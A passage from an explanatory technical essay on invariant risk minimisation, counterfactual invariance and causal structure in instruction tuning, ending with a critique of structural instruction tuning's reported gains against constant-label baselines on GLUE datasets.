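Ordinary training pools the reviews and minimises the average loss. In the pooled data, the food is right and the opinion words are wrong in 21.25% of reviews, while the reverse is true in 11.25%. The food is therefore right about 65% of the time when the cues disagree. A model with access to both cues learns to follow the food, so its accuracy is 85% in training and 10% on the new site.

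An invariant predictor needs a cue that warrants the same confidence on both sites. When the food points to "positive", the review is positive with probability 90% on the first site and 80% on the second, so no single level of confidence is best for both. Combining the cues does not solve this, because when both point to "positive", the probability is 96% on the first site and 92% on the second. When the opinion words point to "positive", the probability is 75% on both sites, so an invariant predictor uses only those words and is 75% accurate on each.

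The comparison has to use probabilities. If training only counted right and wrong answers, "go by the food" would be the best rule on each site, and the condition would not exclude it.

The penalty's weight, λ, must also be large enough. A model that follows the food with 85% confidence is slightly underconfident on the first site and slightly overconfident on the second. Its squared slopes add up to only 0.015, and its loss (cross-entropy, summed over both sites) is 0.85, compared with 1.12 for a model that follows the opinion words. The model that follows the opinion words has the lower total of loss and weighted penalty only if λ exceeds about 19.

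Arjovsky and colleagues ran the experiment with these percentages on images of handwritten digits. The label depended on whether the digit was below five, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, and the colour of the image was the shortcut. Pooled training gave an accuracy of 87.4% on the training sources and 17.1% on the new one. IRM gave 70.8% and 66.9%, not far below a model given only grey images (73.5% and 73.0%).

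IRM gives up some accuracy in return for this protection. If the food also predicted correctly 85% of the time on the third site, the invariant predictor would be ten points less accurate there than the shortcut. It is more accurate only where the shortcut's accuracy falls below 75%.

The full argument for expecting an invariant predictor to do better on new data has four premises:

1. The rule that connects the causes to the right answer is the same in the new environment as in the training environments.
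2. The spurious relations differ between the training environments.
3. The learner can use those differences to find the causal features.
4. The spurious relations change so much in the new environment that relying on them does more harm than good.

Arjovsky and colleagues state the first premise formally. An environment may change any equation in the system as long as the graph has no cycles, the average of Y given its direct causes stays the same, and the noise in Y stays within a finite range. A predictor is invariant across all such environments if and only if it uses just the direct causes of Y, but a learner sees only a few of these environments.

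### When a few sources are not enough

With only a few sources, a mixture of shortcuts can look stable. Suppose the reviewer's choice of emoji is a second shortcut, right 80% of the time on the first site and 90% on the second, the reverse of the food shortcut's accuracies. A model could follow the two shortcuts when they agree and choose at random when they disagree. When they agree, they are right 97% of the time on both sites. The model scores 85% on each site and passes the invariance test, so IRM would select it over the opinion words. If both shortcuts fall to 10% accuracy on a new site, the model's accuracy also falls to 10%.

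*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves a general version of this. In its model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, and d others have a relation that shifts between environments. If the observed data are a linear function of these features, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor when there are more than d training environments, but relies on shifting features when there are d or fewer. The proof assumes unlimited data from each environment, so collecting more examples from the same environments would not fix this.

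Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for non-linear data is worse for IRM. There is always a predictor that behaves almost exactly like the invariant one on the training environments, but like one trained on the pooled data when the test data is far enough from those environments. The IRM penalty is nearly the same for this predictor and the invariant one, because it is computed only on training examples. If the shifting correlations reverse, this predictor's accuracy is close to zero. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and nearly minimises the objective, but not how often training would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several alternatives to IRM.

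*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple example in which IRM prefers an invariant predictor that generalises worse. It also points out that a relation can be invariant in the population and still differ between finite samples. Results on realistic data are consistent with these warnings. In *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024), most of the existing methods compared on WILDS, a benchmark of natural shifts between domains, did about as well as plain pooled training.

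The number of sources seems to be a serious constraint for instruction tuning. FLAN has 62 datasets across twelve types of task, or about five per type, while a text has many incidental features that could shift.

Without labels for the sources, the problem has no general solution. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show this with two processes that produce identical pooled data:

| | Shape is right in source 1, source 2 | Colour is right in source 1, source 2 |
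|---|---|---|
| Shape is the stable feature | 75%, 75% | 80%, 90% |
| Colour is the stable feature | 80%, 70% | 85%, 85% |

In both cases, shape and colour both predict the label correctly in 63.75% of the pooled examples, only shape does in 11.25%, only colour does in 21.25%, and neither does in 3.75%. A learner cannot determine from the pooled examples alone which process produced them, and whichever feature it uses will be the wrong choice for one of the two processes. Lin and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity arises for any pooled data in which the spurious features are related to the label.

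They then built both datasets from coloured digits and tested the models on a new source in which the unstable feature was right 10% of the time:

| Training method | Source labels given | Accuracy when shape is stable | Accuracy when colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which guesses the sources | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

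EIIL succeeded on the first dataset because it assumes that the feature an ordinary model relies on most is the spurious one. That assumption was false on the second dataset. Extra information about each example, such as its date or place of origin, can replace source labels if the spurious relation varies with that information.

Instruction-tuning collections usually record which dataset each example came from, so some of this information exists. But not every way of dividing the data is useful. Arjovsky and colleagues note that splitting a dataset at random leaves no differences to learn from, while splitting it by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations. Datasets for different tasks raise another problem, because the rule for the right answer also differs between them.

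### Whether the text causes the label

Instead of comparing sources, a researcher can name a feature that should not matter and train the model to disregard it. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, introduced the term counterfactual invariance for the aim of such training. Let Z be the unwanted feature and X(z) the text as it would have been if Z had had the value z. The model's answer, f, must not depend on that value:

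f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) for all values z and z'.

Datasets contain only one version of each text, so nobody can check this equation directly. Veitch and colleagues derive statistical conditions that every counterfactually invariant predictor has to meet, and these depend on how the data arose:

| How the data arose | Condition on the predictions |
|---|---|
| The label causes the text | Unrelated to Z among examples with the same label |
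| The text causes the label, and a confounder links Z to the label | Unrelated to Z over all examples |

Suppose the writers of the pizza lovers' reviews formed an opinion and then wrote the review, so that the label causes the text. Since 90% of the pizza reviews and 10% of the sushi reviews are positive, a perfect sentiment model answers "positive" at those same rates. Its answers correlate with the food over the whole dataset, but not within the positive reviews or within the negative ones. A penalty on the overall correlation would push the model away from the right answers even though it never used the food.

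Readers vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it, so the text causes the label. If only a confounder links the label to an unwanted feature, such as the review's sentiment, the predictions of a model that uses only the relevant parts of the text should have no overall correlation with that feature. They can still correlate with it among reviews with the same label. For example, a poorly written review that many readers marked as helpful probably had something else in its favour, such as belonging to a category whose buyers are generous with both praise and votes.

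Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, on Amazon reviews with a penalty for each condition. In one dataset, they attached artificial marks to the words "the" and "a" so that the marks correlated with the star rating. Ratings cause review text, so the first condition applies. Switching the marks changed the predicted label in 1.4% of cases with the matching penalty and in at least 2.8% with the other. In a second dataset where the label causes the text, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to the unwanted feature than no penalty did.

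They also varied the strength of the spurious correlation. Sentiment matched the helpfulness label in 30% of the training reviews. When the match rose to 80% in the test reviews, the model without a penalty did worse than chance. Models with the matching penalty did better, but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set. The model is still judging helpfulness, so these results apply to new domains, not new tasks.

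An instruction-tuning collection contains some tasks in which the text causes the label and others in which the label causes the text. The inference dataset MNLI is of the second kind, because annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. Applying one penalty to the whole collection would therefore be wrong for some of its tasks. Veitch and colleagues also say it is not obvious how to apply their method to question answering, which is a large part of such collections.

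### Features a model must not ignore

A model should not be counterfactually invariant to a feature that affects the answer. The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, which Joshi and colleagues use, help identify such features. For punctuation in a sentiment task, both are close to zero, since adding or removing an exclamation mark seldom turns praise into criticism. For "not", the probability of necessity is high and that of sufficiency is low, so invariance to it would be an error.

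Joshi and colleagues tested the practical consequences on MNLI with RoBERTa-large, a model of the same type as BERT. They added two exclamation marks to a quarter of the examples as an irrelevant feature, and 90% of those examples had the label "neutral". They used word overlap between the two sentences as a necessary feature. It is necessary in their sense because replacing a shared word usually changes whether one sentence follows from the other.

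They first balanced the data so that neither feature predicted the label. A model trained only on examples with exclamation marks then did about equally well on examples without them. A model trained on sentence pairs with high overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, even though overlap did not predict the label. The two groups of pairs require different knowledge. A high-overlap pair may only require knowing that "whole" and "entire" are synonyms, whereas a low-overlap pair may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

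They also removed each feature from the model's internal representation. Removing the exclamation marks hardly affected task accuracy, but removing word overlap lowered it sharply. A developer who wants invariance must therefore first decide which features are irrelevant to the particular task.

### Do causal features carry over to new domains?

The most direct test so far went against the hypothesis. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task has a table of data about people or institutions that divides naturally into domains. They sorted the features by their relation to the target, using published research and medical advice. "Causal" features almost certainly affect the target and are hardly affected by it. A wider "arguably causal" set adds features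 that plausibly affect the target or might both affect it and be affected by it. Some tasks also have anti-causal features, which are effects of the target.

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |

In the diabetes task, the domains are racial groups. The causal features include education and past smoking, and the anti-causal features include high blood pressure. For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained a range of models, from decision-tree ensembles to neural networks, and tuned each method over 50 trials. They chose the best models using data from the training domain, then tested them on the new domain.

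In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were more accurate on the new domain than models with only the causal ones. Models with the arguably causal features came between the two in accuracy. Models with all the features also lost no more accuracy in the move to the new domain than the causal-only models did. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy on new domains. IRM and related methods could be run on the eight tasks with enough training domains, where they typically did no better than standard models restricted to the causal or arguably causal features.

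The comparison is partly between few features and many. A model that predicts deaths in hospital from five columns lacks most of the information the other model uses, and would predict better only under a very large shift. But performance improves steadily from the narrow set of features to the wider set to all of them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that non-causal features are generally harmful. Nastl and Hardt say that their results do not contradict the theory, and conclude that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind.

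Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked at which assumptions failed. On three of the tasks with the largest gaps, many of the features classed as causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, had the least stable relation to the target, while many non-causal features hardly shifted. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the classification was wrong or that unmeasured confounders disturbed the relations. If so, the study tested the available approximations to causal features, and anyone who applies the idea in practice has to work with such approximations too.

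They also simulated data from the equation

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the feature they call causal, r stands for several non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. When s stayed at 1 in the test data, the model with all the features did better. When s became −1, the model with x alone did better. In this equation r contributes to y just as x does, so the simulation is really about whether a relation is stable, whatever its causal status. A symptom can be a reliable guide to an illness in every hospital, and a true cause can have a different effect in each place if its effect depends on something unmeasured.

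A theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, supports a different link between causal knowledge and robustness. They consider an agent that observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a payoff. A shift is an intervention that sets a variable or transforms its values without regard to the other variables, or a random mixture of such interventions. For nearly every system that meets their assumptions, an agent that decides optimally under all these shifts must have learned the causal structure and the probabilities of everything that influences its payoff.

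The proof recovers this knowledge from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent has to guess whether Y is 1 or 0, and we don't know the probability p that Y is 1. We tell the agent that an intervention will set Y to 0 with probability 1 − q and leave it alone otherwise. The probability that Y is 1 is now q·p, so an optimal agent guesses 1 only while q·p is above one half. If we lower q and the agent switches to guessing 0 at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. Repeating this with other interventions reveals the other probabilities and the direction of the arrows.

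The assumptions are strong. The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its payoff, which is true of classification but not of most multi-step work. The best decision must depend on the environment. The agent must also be told what the shift is and handle every possible mixture of shifts. Richens and Everitt relax the requirement that decisions be perfect. If the agent falls slightly short of the best payoff, the recovered model has small errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall.

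According to the theorem, robustness requires causal knowledge, so a system without a causal model must fail under some of these shifts. It may still succeed under the few it meets in practice. The pooled models in the tabular study did not have to handle every intervention, so their success is consistent with the theorem. The theorem also does not imply that dropping non-causal features makes a model robust, because the causal model it describes includes symptoms as well as causes when these matter to the payoff.

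### From a new domain to a new task

All of this applies when the data change but the question stays the same. Richens and Everitt explicitly exclude changes of task, which they treat as changes to the payoff. Peters et al. and Arjovsky et al. also exclude them, because both require the rule that produces Y from its causes to stay the same, and a new task replaces that rule. For example, when the instruction changes from "Is this review positive or negative?" to "Which food is this review about?", the right answer has a different cause.

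One can try to bring new tasks back into the theory by treating the instruction as another input. If T is the instruction, A the wording of the opinion and F the food, a single equation covers every task:

Y := h(T, A, F, noise).

The function h now stays the same, and a new task is just a new value of T. But the learner has only seen h at the instructions in its training data. Suppose these are the two questions above, and the new instruction is "Does the reviewer like pizza?":

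| Instruction | What determines the answer | In training |
|---|---|---|
| Is this review positive or negative? | A | Yes |
| Which food is this review about? | F | Yes |
| Does the reviewer like pizza? | A and F together | No |

Reviews from a hundred more websites could establish beyond doubt that A determines the first answer and F the second, but they would provide no evidence about the third. Two functions can agree on every review under both training instructions and give opposite answers under the new one. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly see no reason to expect a predictor to work on inputs unlike any in training unless the rule has some simple structure. They suggest compositional structure as one possibility.

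For new tasks, we also need to assume that the instruction determines which reusable mechanisms apply. Under this assumption, a model that has learned to recognise opinions and foods can use both abilities for the question about pizza, if it can work out from the wording which abilities to use and how to combine them. The assumption is plausible for this question, but less so for "Is this review sarcastic?" if no training task required the model to notice sarcasm.

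Some theory supports this. *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (2023) summarises earlier work that describes a new domain as a change in only a few causal mechanisms, so a model with the right structure may be able to keep the rest. Richens and Everitt also prove that a complete causal model is enough to find the best decisions for *any* payoff that depends on the modelled variables. An agent with such a model could therefore take on a new task without more data, but only if it knew exactly what the new payoff was. An instruction in ordinary language would have to specify that payoff. *General agents contain world models* (2025), a follow-up on agents that pursue varied goals, suggests that generalising to new domains and to new tasks may require different degrees of causal knowledge.

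Invariance training can even hurt a model on a new task, as a pair of artificial tasks from Joshi and colleagues shows. Both tasks use sequences of ten numbers. In the first, the label is 1 if the first two numbers are the same, whether or not the sequence contains a 2. In the second, the presence of a 2 reverses the label. A model that has learned to ignore the 2 can solve the first task in any domain, but if half the sequences in the second task contain a 2, it can do no better than chance on that task.

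Invariance therefore has to depend on the instruction. Training on many tasks may encourage this, because a feature that is irrelevant to one task is often the answer to another, but it does not guarantee it. T0++ and Flan-T5 often kept judging inference when the prompt asked for something else, so a model can have a useful mechanism and still apply it to the wrong instruction. Chen and colleagues add the missing premise that all tasks share a causal graph.

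## Structural instruction tuning: one causal graph for many tasks

Chen and colleagues propose structural instruction tuning (SIT), a training method based on the shared graph. Others had already added causal penalties to models trained on several tasks, but SIT is the most direct attempt to improve zero-shot generalisation through causal structure. The model has a component for each part of the graph and uses the instruction to select which parts should affect the answer.

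### The same factors, with different arrows for each task

In the graph, D stands for the properties of a dataset, such as who wrote its texts. L₁ to Lₙ are latent factors, unobserved properties of language that all tasks share. X is the text, and Y is the right answer for task t. Chen and colleagues suggest that the factors might include vocabulary, syntax, what a text literally describes and the feelings it conveys. The equations are

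L_i ~ p(L_i | D), X_t := f_X(all the factors) + noise, Y_t := f_Y(the factors that task t needs) + noise,

where "~" means "has the distribution".

Every factor helps produce the text, but only some determine the answer, Y. The answer depends on the feelings in sentiment analysis and on the literal content in topic classification. Changing the task changes which factors have arrows to Y, but not the factors themselves. A model that has learned to ignore food words will struggle to say which food a review is about. A model that follows the graph avoids this problem because it still represents the food and leaves it out only when the task doesn't need it.

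For sentiment analysis with two factors, the graph looks like this:

```
      ┌──> tone ──┬──> Y (sentiment)
D ────┤           └──> X (text)
      └──> food ─────> X (text)
```

No arrow leads from food to sentiment, but the path Y ← tone ← D → food connects them. A path like this, which runs through a common cause, is called a backdoor path. Suppose 90% of the reviews in one dataset are about pizza and 90% are positive, while both figures are 10% in another dataset of the same size. Within each dataset, food and tone are unrelated.

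| Data | Positive, among pizza reviews | Positive, among other reviews |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 90% | 90% |
| Second dataset | 10% | 10% |
| Both pooled | 82% | 18% |

A model trained on the pooled data can use the food to guess which dataset a review came from, and then use the dataset to guess the review's sentiment. If the model used only the tone, the backdoor path would do no harm.

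The equations do not cover every spurious correlation. They make the factors independent of each other once D is known, so food and tone can be related across datasets but not within one. In Chen and colleagues' example of the pizza lovers' reviews, the two are related within a single dataset. Representing that relation would require D to vary from review to review, or another variable between D and the factors, such as what each writer set out to say. This independence assumption is hard to drop because the proof that follows relies on it.

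### When the factors can be separated

To use tone and ignore food, a model must first represent them separately. Because the factors are unobserved, this depends on their identifiability, which is whether the true factors can be recovered from the data without being mixed together. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, identifiability depends only on which tasks use which factors, and requires that no two factors are used by exactly the same set of tasks.

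Take three tasks and four factors, with a 1 where the task needs the factor:

| Task | Tone | Subject | Facts | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Topic classification | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Summarisation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This case fails because subject and facts have identical columns, so every task that receives one also receives the other. A model could store half of the information about the subject under "facts" and half of the facts under "subject", undo the swap in every task, and fit the data equally well. No amount of data from these three tasks would reveal the mixture.

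Mixing the two factors does no harm on the three training tasks, because none of those tasks requires separating them. The mixture matters for a new task that needs the facts but not the subject, because the model could not select the facts without also selecting part of the subject.

Now suppose that topic classification needs only the subject:

| Task | Tone | Subject | Facts | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
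| Sentiment analysis | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Topic classification | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Summarisation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four columns differ, and the case passes. The proof separates the factors by a kind of subtraction:

- Topic classification needs only the subject, which isolates that factor.
- Taking summarisation's factors away from those of sentiment analysis leaves the tone.
- Taking the tone away from sentiment analysis leaves the emphasis.
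- Taking the subject and the emphasis away from summarisation leaves the facts.

Each subtraction of sets corresponds to a subtraction of equations in the proof. It assumes a learned model that fits the data exactly, so the model's probabilities equal the true ones. A Fourier transform removes the noise, and taking logarithms turns the product over independent factors into a sum. Subtracting one task's sum from another's leaves an equation with fewer factors, and repeating this gives each factor its own equation. Each learned factor then matches the true one up to a reordering and a constant shift of the statistics that describe it.

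To write the condition as a matrix equation, let A be the table of zeros and ones, with m rows for the tasks and n columns for the factors. The condition is

𝟙( (1/m) · [AᵀA + (1 − A)ᵀ(1 − A)] − I ) = 0.

AᵀA counts, for each pair of factors, the tasks that use both. The second product counts the tasks that use neither. Their sum divided by m is the share of tasks that treat the two factors alike. Subtracting the identity matrix I removes each factor's perfect agreement with itself, and 𝟙 turns every remaining 1 into a 1 and everything else into a 0. The shares for the two cases, before subtracting I, are as follows:

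```
            Failing case                    Passing case
        Tone Subj Fact Emph             Tone Subj Fact Emph
Tone      1    0    0   2/3       Tone    1    0   1/3  2/3
Subj      0    1    1   1/3       Subj    0    1   2/3  1/3
Fact      0    1    1   1/3       Fact   1/3  2/3   1   2/3
Emph     2/3  1/3  1/3   1        Emph   2/3  1/3  2/3   1
```

In the failing case there is a 1 off the diagonal, where subject meets facts. In the passing case there is none.

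The condition limits how many factors a set of tasks can separate. With m tasks there are 2^m − 1 different groups of one or more tasks, so five tasks can separate at most 31 factors that are used in some task. Factors used in no task all have the same column of zeros, so the condition allows only one of them. Real texts have many properties that are irrelevant to every training task, and the theory has to treat them as a single factor. That is acceptable as long as no task depends on these properties, but a new task might depend on one of them.

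### What the proof assumes

The theorem also requires four assumptions about how the data arise:

| Assumption | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Bijectivity | The functions from factors to text and from factors to answer are reversible |
| Denoising | The noise has a form that a Fourier transform can remove |
| Transformation | The statistics that describe each factor's distribution are smooth and not redundant |
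| Variety | There are enough datasets, and their properties differ enough |

Chen and colleagues call these four assumptions mild and note that other work on identifiability uses them too. The second and third are technical conditions that common distributions, such as the normal, satisfy. The first and fourth are much harder to accept for the tasks in the study.

A bijective function gives a different output for every input, so one can work back from the output to the input. This is a reasonable idealisation for text, because long texts can differ in an enormous number of ways. It is impossible for a sentiment label, which has only two values, whereas tone has infinitely many if it varies continuously. One can't tell from the label "positive" whether the reviewer was mildly pleased or delighted. Chen and colleagues represent answers as vectors of numbers, but two possible answers still give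 only two vectors. The noise doesn't help, because the assumption concerns the function before any noise is added.

The proof can't simply drop this assumption for labels. The text depends on all the factors, so only the answers show which factors belong to which task, and the subtraction works by reversing the functions that produce those answers. Three of the five types of task in the training data (topic classification, paraphrase detection and sentiment analysis) have a short list of possible answers, so the theorem doesn't apply to them as it stands, though a weaker version might.

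The variety assumption requires at least *nk* + 1 datasets, where *n* is the number of components in the largest factor and *k* is the number of statistics that describe each component. A factor that is a single normally distributed number has two statistics, its mean and its spread, so it needs 1 × 2 + 1 = 3 datasets. A factor made up of 1,024 such numbers, the width of the vectors inside the model that Chen and colleagues use, would need 2,049 datasets, and they train on nine. The proof also compares datasets to cancel terms specific to each task's function, so it seems to need several datasets for each task. The training data include two for most tasks and one for paraphrase detection.

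The theorem's proof also assumes that the learned factors have arrows to the same answers as the true factors. In practice, nobody knows the true arrows, so the model has to learn its own table of zeros and ones to represent them. Keeping the columns of that table distinct does not ensure that it matches the true arrows.

### How the model follows the graph

Chen and colleagues built SIT on BART-large, a language model of about 400 million parameters with an encoder that reads text and a decoder that writes it. Each task has a fixed instruction, such as "Summarize the document", and classification instructions also list the possible answers. Six trained vectors that don't correspond to words accompany the instruction. The model then works in four steps:

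1. The encoder reads the instruction and the text and summarises them in one vector. A linear layer turns this vector into representations of the n factors, where n is between 4 and 16.
2. A separate branch reads only the instruction and produces a 0 or 1 for each factor. This list is the mask, and it corresponds to the task's row in the table.
3. A reconstruction decoder receives a combination of all the factors and tries to write out the original text. The model needs this decoder only during training.
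4. A prediction decoder receives a combination of the factors that have a 1 in the mask, and writes the answer.

The mask starts as an ordinary score for each factor. The model multiplies the score by a number between 50 and 200, converts the result into a probability and draws a 0 or 1 with that probability. The multiplication makes the draw nearly certain. For example, a score of 0.05 times 100 is 5, which corresponds to a probability of 99.3%. Training can't adjust parameters through a random draw, so it uses a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax.

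Training minimises the sum of four losses:

L = L_rec + L_pre + λ_uic · L_uic + λ_dis · L_dis.

The reconstruction loss, L_rec, is high when the model fails to reproduce the text, so minimising it helps the factors retain the text's content. The prediction loss, L_pre, is high when the model gives a low probability to the right answer. The identifiability loss, L_uic, penalises two factors that serve the same tasks, and the task distinction loss, L_dis, penalises two tasks that use the same factors. The weights λ_uic and λ_dis are between 0 and 1.

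L_uic is a smooth version of the matrix condition. For each pair of factors, it takes the share of training tasks on which their columns match and raises it to a high power, such as 50. With five tasks, a pair that matches on all five contributes 1, while a pair that matches on four contributes 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.00001. Only identical columns therefore add noticeably to the loss. L_dis compares the rows in the same way.

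None of the four losses penalises the use of a spurious factor. Suppose the model has separated food from tone. Because no model identifies tone perfectly, the prediction loss would favour a mask that keeps food wherever food is the better predictor, as in the pizza lovers' reviews. Even if the model did identify tone perfectly, so that food added nothing to its predictions, keeping or dropping food would not change the prediction loss. The task distinction loss requires only that other tasks use a different set of factors. SIT's losses, unlike invariant risk minimisation, do not use information about which dataset an example came from.

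The architecture also departs from the graph. In the graph, the factors are the same for every task, but SIT's encoder processes the instruction along with the text, so the third factor may represent different things in sentiment analysis and summarisation. Information may also bypass the mask. In an ordinary BART model, the decoder can attend to every word of the input, and Chen and colleagues do not say that they removed this connection. If it remains, the decoder can still access the word "pizza" when the mask has removed the food factor.

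Success on a new task depends on the second step, where the model has to produce a suitable mask from an instruction it has never seen, having learned from instructions for five types of task. The theorem addresses whether the factors behind the training tasks can be separated, but it doesn't show that the wording of an instruction for a sixth type will select the right ones.

### The reported gains

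The study used 21 datasets, counting the two parts of MNLI separately:

| Type of task | Training datasets | Held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | XSum, CNN/DailyMail | Gigaword |
| Reading comprehension | DuoRC (two versions) | SQuAD |
| Topic classification | AG News, TREC | DBpedia |
| Paraphrase detection | PAWS | MRPC, QQP |
| Sentiment analysis | IMDB, Yelp | SST-2 |
| Linguistic acceptability | None | CoLA |
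| Natural language inference | None | MNLI (two parts), QNLI, RTE, WNLI |

The held-out datasets in the first five rows test new domains, and those in the last two rows test new tasks. The separation is less strict than in the FLAN study, because Chen and colleagues kept paraphrase datasets in training when they tested on inference.

They compared SIT with ordinary instruction tuning, which used the same BART model, training data and instructions, and with multi-task fine-tuning, which used no instructions. The table gives selected results for SIT and ordinary instruction tuning. Gigaword and SQuAD scores are Rouge-L, and the others are accuracy.

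| Dataset | What is new | Ordinary tuning | SIT | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | Inputs | 55.79 | 76.75 | 20.96 | 37.6% |
| TREC | Inputs | 65.0 | 85.4 | 20.4 | 31.4% |
| Gigaword | Domain | 12.51 | 20.08 | 7.57 | 60.5% |
| SQuAD | Domain | 61.87 | 70.29 | 8.42 | 13.6% |
| MRPC | Domain | 31.62 | 70.1 | 38.5 | 121.7% |
| DBpedia | Domain | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
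| MNLI, matched | Task | 31.82 | 39.62 | 7.80 | 24.5% |
| MNLI, mismatched | Task | 31.85 | 39.89 | 8.04 | 25.2% |
| RTE | Task | 47.29 | 62.09 | 14.80 | 31.3% |
| WNLI | Task | 56.34 | 56.34 | 0 | 0% |
| CoLA | Task | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | – |

SIT did better than ordinary tuning on all nine training datasets, five of the six new-domain datasets and four of the six new-task datasets, and tied on the other three. According to the abstract, the method improves zero-shot ability on unseen datasets and tasks. The introduction highlights the relative gains on Gigaword and RTE. The 60.5% relative gain on Gigaword is an increase of 7.57 points from a very low starting score, and SQuAD gained more points.

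The baseline also appears weak. On TREC, a dataset in the training mixture, ordinary instruction tuning scored 65.0, while fine-tuning the same model without instructions scored 80.8. In the FLAN study, instruction tuning worsened the held-out performance of 8-billion-parameter models, which are about 20 times the size of BART-large.

### Scores that match a constant answer

Several of the baseline's scores are exactly what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. The GLUE benchmark, from which most of the held-out classification datasets come, has public development sets, so anyone can count the labels:

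| Development set | Ordinary tuning | Items | Items answered correctly | Matching label count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 31.62% | 408 | 129 | 129 "not a paraphrase" |
| MNLI, matched | 31.82% | 9,815 | 3,123 | 3,123 "neutral" |
| RTE | 47.29% | 277 | 131 | 131 "not entailment" |
| WNLI | 56.34% | 71 | 40 | 40 "not entailment" |

MRPC has 279 pairs that are paraphrases and 129 that are not, so answering "not a paraphrase" every time would score 129 / 408 = 31.62%. On the mismatched part of MNLI, answering "neutral" every time would score 3,129 / 9,832 = 31.82%. The baseline scored 31.85%, a difference of about three items.

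A model giving varied answers could reach one of these totals by chance, but it is unlikely to reach all of them. Chen and colleagues also trained two versions of SIT, each without one of the two penalties, and both scored exactly 31.62 on MRPC, the same score as the full model. Three models that really compared the sentences would be unlikely to all get 129 right.

The problem seems to begin in training. In PAWS, the paraphrase dataset in the training mixture, 55.8% of the test pairs are not paraphrases, and the baseline scored 55.79%. It apparently learned to answer "no" to every pair. Doing the same on MRPC, where most pairs are paraphrases, would score 31.62%. Chen and colleagues suggest that PAWS had too few training examples for ordinary tuning to learn the task. If so, the large gain on MRPC compares a model that learned something about paraphrases with one that learned nothing, and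 doesn't measure whether a learned skill carries over to a new domain.

A more informative comparison is with the best constant label, the one that is most common in each development set:

| Dataset | What is new | Best constant label | SIT | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | Domain | 279 / 408 = 68.38% | 70.1% | +1.7 |
| QQP | Domain | 25,545 / 40,430 = 63.18% | 68.24% | +5.1 |
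| MNLI, matched | Task | 3,479 / 9,815 = 35.45% | 39.62% | +4.2 |
| MNLI, mismatched | Task | 3,463 / 9,832 = 35.22% | 39.89% | +4.7 |
| QNLI | Task | 2,761 / 5,463 = 50.54% | 55.96% | +5.4 |
| RTE | Task | 146 / 277 = 52.71% | 62.09% | +9.4 |
| WNLI | Task | 40 / 71 = 56.34% | 56.34% | 0 |
| CoLA | Task | 721 / 1,043 = 69.13% | 0% | −69.1 |

The MNLI figures are typical of that dataset. According to NYU, always choosing the most common label gives 36.5% and 35.6% accuracy on the MNLI test sets.

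Always giving the most common label is a demanding baseline for a practical zero-shot system, which doesn't know which label that is, but it is the right baseline for judging whether a score requires reading the text. Against this baseline, the gain on RTE falls from 14.8 points to 9.4, and the gain on matched MNLI falls from 7.8 to 4.2. The gain on MRPC almost disappears because SIT got only seven more items right than the constant answer, a difference that could easily be chance. On WNLI, SIT's score equals the constant-label score.

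SIT beats the constant-label baseline by modest margins on MNLI, QQP and RTE. The margins on MNLI and QQP are far too large to be chance, given the thousands of items in each set, and the margin on RTE, 26 items out of 277, is about three standard errors. SIT must have used something in those texts, but it could have been a spurious cue, because any feature that correlates with the label, causal or not, can raise a score above that baseline.

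The meaning of a zero on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, depends on the metric. *GLUE* (2018) uses Matthews correlation, which is zero for any constant answer. Chen and colleagues say they used accuracy. Under accuracy, always answering "acceptable" would score 69.13% and always answering "unacceptable" 30.87%, so a zero means that the models never answered correctly, presumably because they used words outside the list of permitted answers. Chen and colleagues attribute the zeros to labels that the models had never seen in training. On DBpedia, where the scores were 0.50%, they found models answering "Business" when the right category was "Company". The instructions for both datasets listed the permitted answers, so both methods failed to use an explicit part of them.

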